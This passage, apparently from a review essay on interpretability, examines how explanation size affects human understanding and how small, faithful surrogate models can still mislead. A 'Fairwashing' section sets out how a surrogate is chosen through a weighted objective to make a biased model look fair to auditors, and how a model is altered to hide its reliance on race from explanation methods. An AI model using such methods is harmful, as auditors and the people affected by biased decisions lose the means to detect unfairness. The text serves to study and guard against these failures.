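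Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but it made no significant difference when there was one. The formula didn't make people worse in the third experiment either, in which they had thought about each apartment before they saw the model.

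These results on mistakes are mostly about whether people could see the model's formula, not how large the model was. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the errors, and the fourth experiment used only two-feature models. Size did seem to matter when people could see the formula. In the first two experiments, those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at simulating the model, deviated most from its predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

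A readable formula can also help people find errors by letting them work out where the model will fail. The researchers used the coefficients this way to choose the apartment with three bathrooms. A small, visible model may therefore help an expert who has time to study it, even if it doesn't help a layperson checking one prediction after another.

Longer explanations can also lead people to rely on a model too much. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and co-authors of software that advises on medical decisions. In that study, overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to over-rely on the software. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but reduced trust. A shorter explanation is safer if the advice is often wrong, but it may lead people to ignore good advice.

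### When longer rules seem more convincing

People don't always prefer the shorter of two rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues used 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that covered the same or a similar number of cases. Participants were asked which rule was more plausible and told they didn't have to check whether either was correct. Across five experiments on what makes a rule plausible, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they preferred longer ones.

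The mushroom data show why a longer rule might appeal. One learned rule classifies foul-smelling mushrooms as poisonous and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. Another has five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and no bruises, and covers 2,192. Neither covers any edible mushrooms. The first rule is easier to apply, but the second describes more of what the mushrooms it covers have in common. Similarly, a trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but someone who has never seen an elephant would learn more from a list that also mentions its size, tusks and ears.

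Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility. A model is more plausible if people are more likely to accept it, and more comprehensible if they make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. The preference for longer rules concerns only plausibility, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people take longer to use them.

People can also be wrong to find a rule plausible. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, which cannot be true. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss this as one reason extra conditions might make a rule more convincing. If so, asking people which explanation they prefer could favor explanations with irrelevant detail.

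Other evidence on length is mixed. In a 2011 study, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of models. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as showing that more complex models are harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite it as showing that larger models can sometimes be easier. In a small qualitative study from 2013, Kulesza and co-authors found that people needed complete explanations of a recommendation system to form an accurate picture of how it worked.

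### Explanation size as an evaluation metric

Researchers often use the size of an explanation to evaluate it without involving readers. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automatic measures of explanation quality and found 362 papers that proposed a new measure or a variant of one. It sorted these measures into 41 groups. Explanation size was the third most common, with 51 papers, after comparing explanations with known right answers (119) and changing the inputs that an explanation marks as important (75). These figures don't show how often researchers use each measure, because the review left out papers that only applied existing ones.

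Measures of size include the number of leaves in a tree, conditions in a rule, features marked as important, words in a text and bytes in a file. Dembinsky and colleagues treat all of them as proxies for interpretability, which they write can only be measured by tests with people. They warn that a measure may stop being informative once a method optimises for it. Tree regularization, for example, trains networks so that the trees copying them have short average paths, so a short path is then poor evidence that people will find the tree easy to use.

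Some papers connect their measure to results from studies of people. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains image classifiers with lists of concepts and reports the share of explanations that have at most K concepts. It cites a study by Ramaswamy and co-authors in which the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with a maximum of eight. Most of the new method's explanations have eight or fewer. The study is a better basis for choosing a limit than intuition, but it doesn't show that people can use the new method's explanations, which may contain different concepts and serve a different purpose.

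Even less evidence supports comparing sizes across types of model. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) propose "decision complexity", the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. They count every node in a tree and every coefficient in a linear formula, and suggest that models with higher counts tend to be harder to simulate. The five-leaf tree and the eight-feature apartment formula both score 9 by this measure. But a person using the tree answers at most four yes-or-no questions, while using the formula requires eight multiplications and adding the results.

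The evidence from human studies supports using a model's size to predict how long people will take to simulate it, provided the models being compared have the same format. Even then, the number of new concepts or the depth of the path may predict that time better than total length. The evidence doesn't justify using size to predict whether people will catch a model's errors or rely on it appropriately.

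The experiments also tested only small models. Lage and colleagues' rule sets had at most ten main lines, Piltaver and colleagues' trees had at most 11 leaves, and the apartment formulas had at most eight features. By contrast, the tree that copied the Amazon text classifier had more than 5,500 nodes, and a typical circuit in Zhang's unpruned vision transformer had about 11,000. Nobody could simulate either by hand in a reasonable time, so halving their size might make no practical difference to a reader.

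## Can a small, accurate surrogate still mislead?

A surrogate can be small enough to read and agree with a network on almost every input, yet still mislead people about the network. Measuring fidelity more carefully exposes some of these problems, but others remain even when the surrogate matches the network on every input tested.

### Rare cases

Fidelity is an average, so a surrogate can be wrong every time on an uncommon kind of input and still score well. In the four-input example, the two-leaf tree has a fidelity of 15/16 but gets the all-ones input wrong. A surrogate with 99% fidelity could disagree with a medical network about every patient with a disease that affects one person in a hundred.

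Such errors also undermine a surrogate's explanations. According to the two-leaf tree, the output is 1 because x₁ is 1. But x₁ is also 1 in the all-ones input, for which the network outputs 0. Marques-Silva mentions a similar case, in which an explanation fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one.

Distillation can hide rare cases. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) finds, using simulated data and small language models, that when a teacher concentrates more on likely outputs, its student does too and covers less of the full range. The student's text may look better on average but leave out unusual things that the original data contained.

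One remedy is to measure fidelity separately for each important group of inputs, but this works only for groups that someone thinks to check. Random testing can miss rare disagreements. If a surrogate disagrees with the network on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of finding no disagreement.

### New kinds of input

A surrogate can also match a network on familiar inputs and diverge from it on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers that learned to close brackets in the right order. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks learned a method much like one a person might write. The first attention layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket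 still open.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer. Attention compares a list of numbers from the current position with a list from each earlier position to determine which positions to take information from. They reduced these lists to their main directions of variation, a common way to make a network's activity easier to plot. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

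The main directions, which vary most across the training data, seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. Those facts are often enough for familiar patterns, but the network needs finer distinctions for new ones.

Another simplification, which forced the attention onto the single position with the highest score, made the network look better than it was. This version matched the original closely except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often.

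The same problem appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, agreement with the original network was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for names that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one particular head cut agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

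Later studies support this conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which circuits and sparse autoencoders often failed to generalise. The pruned pronoun circuits described earlier also failed when both names had the same gender. Fitting a surrogate to a wider range of inputs should help in some cases, but Friedman and colleagues point out that simplification can drop a feature because it varies too little, even when that feature is important for new inputs.

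### Students that don't match their teachers

Distilled networks are often nearly as accurate as their teachers. When both are almost always right, they must agree on almost every case, so it is reasonable to treat the distilled network as a copy. Hinton and colleagues' large and small digit networks made so few errors that they must have agreed on at least 98.5% of test images. But two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time could agree on as few as 40% of cases.

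*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student network agreed with its teacher. The two often had the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement was only about 77%. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many training methods reached 86% agreement.

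Even these figures may overstate how much the students learned from their own teachers, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. As a check, Stanton and colleagues trained other students to copy a different teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if they didn't copy them exactly. When a single network taught another with the same architecture, adding artificial images to the training data made the student agree more with its teacher but lowered the student's accuracy.

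The student failed to match its teacher mainly because training was difficult. Giving the student more or different data helped only a little, and it didn't fully match its teacher even on the images used for distillation. In one experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student's weights part of the way from random values to the teacher's. Starting a quarter of the way made little difference, but starting three-eighths of the way brought agreement close to 100%.

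As with greedy tree extraction, a perfect copy existed but the search didn't find it. The size of the smallest student found to match a network well is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest possible surrogate.

A student can also resemble its teacher in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examined students that were about as accurate as networks trained without a teacher, or slightly less so. Images altered to fool the teacher fooled these students more often than the networks trained without one, so the students had picked up some of the teacher's weaknesses.

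Other properties, such as calibration, may not carry over to the surrogate. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that ordinary distillation doesn't necessarily preserve calibration. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with ensembles, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

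### Many explanations can fit

Several surrogates can match a network equally well yet suggest different accounts of how it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general way to describe this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

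The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate, and defines the task of explaining a network by three choices:

- The queries are the questions that the explanation should answer, along with how much weight each one gets. A query might ask what the network outputs for some input, or what it would output if we forced one of its units to 0.
- The admissible surrogates are the forms that an explanation may take, such as circuits or linear formulas.
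- The discrepancy measure D determines how bad each wrong answer is.

The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average discrepancy over the queries q:

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

The opening section's definition of a surrogate's error is a special case in which the queries concern only outputs, the admissible surrogates are the class G, and D is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise.

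If several explanations tie for the lowest score, the queries can't determine which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of ties. Underspecification occurs when many different models can fit the same data. It mainly affects methods based on patterns in a network's outputs or activity, and restricting which surrogates are allowed helps. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as ablation, and the remedy is to test more kinds of intervention.

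The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals X. If we ablate either unit alone by fixing it at 0, the output still equals X. A search for the smallest circuit therefore finds two answers, A alone and B alone. The units play identical roles, so no sensible preference for simplicity would favor one over the other.

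An intervention shows that both circuits are incomplete. If we force A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit with only B still predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units gives the right answer every time, and it is the largest.

### Counting the alternatives

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

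Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' steps, even under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the search that started with circuits.

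These counts somewhat overstate the problem, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But many of the explanations describe different algorithms. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results don't show how many explanations a large language model has, but there is no clear reason to expect only one.

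In these experiments, choosing the smallest explanation was not enough to decide which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

Even a single exact tree can suggest more than one reason for an output. One example is the earlier function that outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. The six-leaf tree that a greedy search builds may reach an output of 1 by checking that x₂ is 1, x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1. If we drop either of the first two checks, the remaining two still guarantee the output. Marques-Silva cites evidence that explanations taken from trees can contain any number of unnecessary conditions.

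### Would a random network give the same result?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same explanation method to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If explanations of the random networks score just as well, a high score for the trained network is not evidence of what it learned. For B random networks, the test calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

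A small p means random networks seldom score as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to linear probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers passed.

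In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They reached an R² of about 0.45 on the model's initial representations, before any layer had processed them. Passing these representations through random layers lowered the score to about 0.38. Probes on the trained layers scored higher than this, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So training had added some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

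The same test would be useful for surrogate size. If trees of the same size copy trained and random networks equally well, a small tree is poor evidence that training found a simple rule. Even if an explanation passes the test, thousands of others might pass too.

### Choosing a surrogate that flatters the network

When many surrogates fit, a dishonest company can pick the one that makes its model look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this for discrimination. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a particular prediction. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of rules that minimise

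(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A larger β puts more weight on looking fair. The table shows the surrogates they selected for two random forests.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Fidelity | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | Gender | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | Race | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

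An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the first forest, but as the least influential in its surrogate.

The second surrogate's fidelity is low enough to make an auditor suspicious, but later results were stronger. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, to copy several kinds of model, including neural networks. They used four measures of fairness and, in every combination, found a surrogate with less than half the original's unfairness. The surrogates' fidelity was above 92% for income, 96% for a bank's marketing data, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit-card defaults.

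The surrogates were usually about as faithful, and looked about as fair, on people who weren't used to build them. Many also copied other models well. One surrogate had 95% fidelity to the income network it was built to copy and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. An auditor therefore can't rely on new cases or an updated model to reveal that a surrogate is misleading.

High fidelity offers little protection against being misled. Suppose a network approves loans for 30% of men and 10% of women. A surrogate could agree with the network on 95% of people in each group and still approve 25% of men and 15% of women, which would halve the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

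*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a check that compares a surrogate's fidelity across groups. A large difference can suggest fairwashing, although any imperfect surrogate may have some difference. This check would miss the problem with the loan surrogate, since its fidelity is 95% for both groups. Checking the direction of the errors would reveal it, because all the errors favour women over men. An auditor who can see the network's own decisions can more simply calculate the gap from those.

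Aïvodji and colleagues suggest finding the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If some look fair and others don't, a single fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the network is fair. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on the income data.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines a related attack that hides a model's reliance on a protected feature such as race. The altered model behaves normally on real data but differently on the artificial inputs that popular explanation methods use. AXE, a new measure of explanation quality, always scored the correct explanation better than the misleading ones. That is encouraging, but no known check can rule out fairwashing in general.

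### Agreeing on the answer for different reasons

People sometimes use one language model as a surrogate for another. Researchers can't look inside closed models such as GPT-4o, so they study open ones and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this hope on 11 models. Their main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages, and they compared the models at three levels:

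- Prediction fidelity measures whether two models favour "yes" over "no" to a similar degree on the same questions.
- Attribution fidelity measures whether deleting the same part of a prompt changes that preference in a similar way.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the models, such as how much attention they give to each sentence. It can be measured only for open models.

For most comparisons, the score was the R² of a straight-line fit between the two models' results. The median across pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions, but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words.

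Attention patterns agreed even more closely than predictions did, with a median of 0.90 among the open models. But one model's attention explained well under 1% of the variation in how deleting sentences affected another model. Two models can therefore attend to the same sentences and still rely on different ones for their answers. Deleting a sentence tended to change the models' final activations by similar amounts (0.84) but not in similar directions (0.20), and the direction determines which answer the change favours.

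The gap between prediction and attribution fidelity comes partly from how the scores work. If two models usually give the right answer, their preferences form a "yes" cluster and a "no" cluster, which raises R² even if the models agree about little within each cluster. Deletion effects don't have this problem because they measure changes in preference. When the correct answer was "yes", the median scores were 0.50 for prediction and 0.43 for attribution. When it was "no", they were 0.41 and 0.43. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity. Agreement at one level therefore doesn't guarantee agreement at another, but the results don't show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

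Chlenski and colleagues also found a way to tell when a surrogate is more trustworthy. They used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. When one part of the prompt strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. On the other two-thirds of the questions, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help distinguish these cases.

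None of these models was built to copy another, so a surrogate trained for that purpose might do better. The study also left out the GPT-5 and Claude families because they don't provide the probabilities the method requires.

### Is a surrogate just an idealization?

Scientists often use models they know to be false. A physicist may ignore air resistance when predicting how a ball falls, because including it would complicate the calculation without changing the answer much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to neural networks, drawing on *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, a 2017 book by the philosopher Angela Potochnik. On this view, a network has no single correct description, and we should judge a surrogate by how well it serves a particular purpose.

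This is a good defence against some of the objections. A phone company that wants a fast, accurate classifier has no reason to care whether a student makes the same mistakes as its teacher. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's outputs on ordinary inputs can use any of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Rare errors may also be acceptable if they do little harm, and a surrogate used only to predict a network's answers doesn't need to compute them in the same way.

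The defence fails when the surrogate doesn't serve the purpose. Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks are poor guides to how the originals handle new inputs. Average fidelity is inadequate for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour. The comparison with physics also doesn't cover every case of competing explanations. The two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but the circuits with only A or only B make different predictions when we force one of those units to 1.

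The defence fails most clearly for fairwashing. The surrogate serves the company's purpose very well, but it misleads the auditor about the one thing the auditor wants to know.

Judging surrogates by their purpose also lets researchers choose the purpose after seeing which surrogate they can build. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes that they state the queries, the admissible surrogates and the discrepancy measure. Once those are fixed, it is a factual question which surrogate is best. Researchers could still choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, but readers could see that they had.
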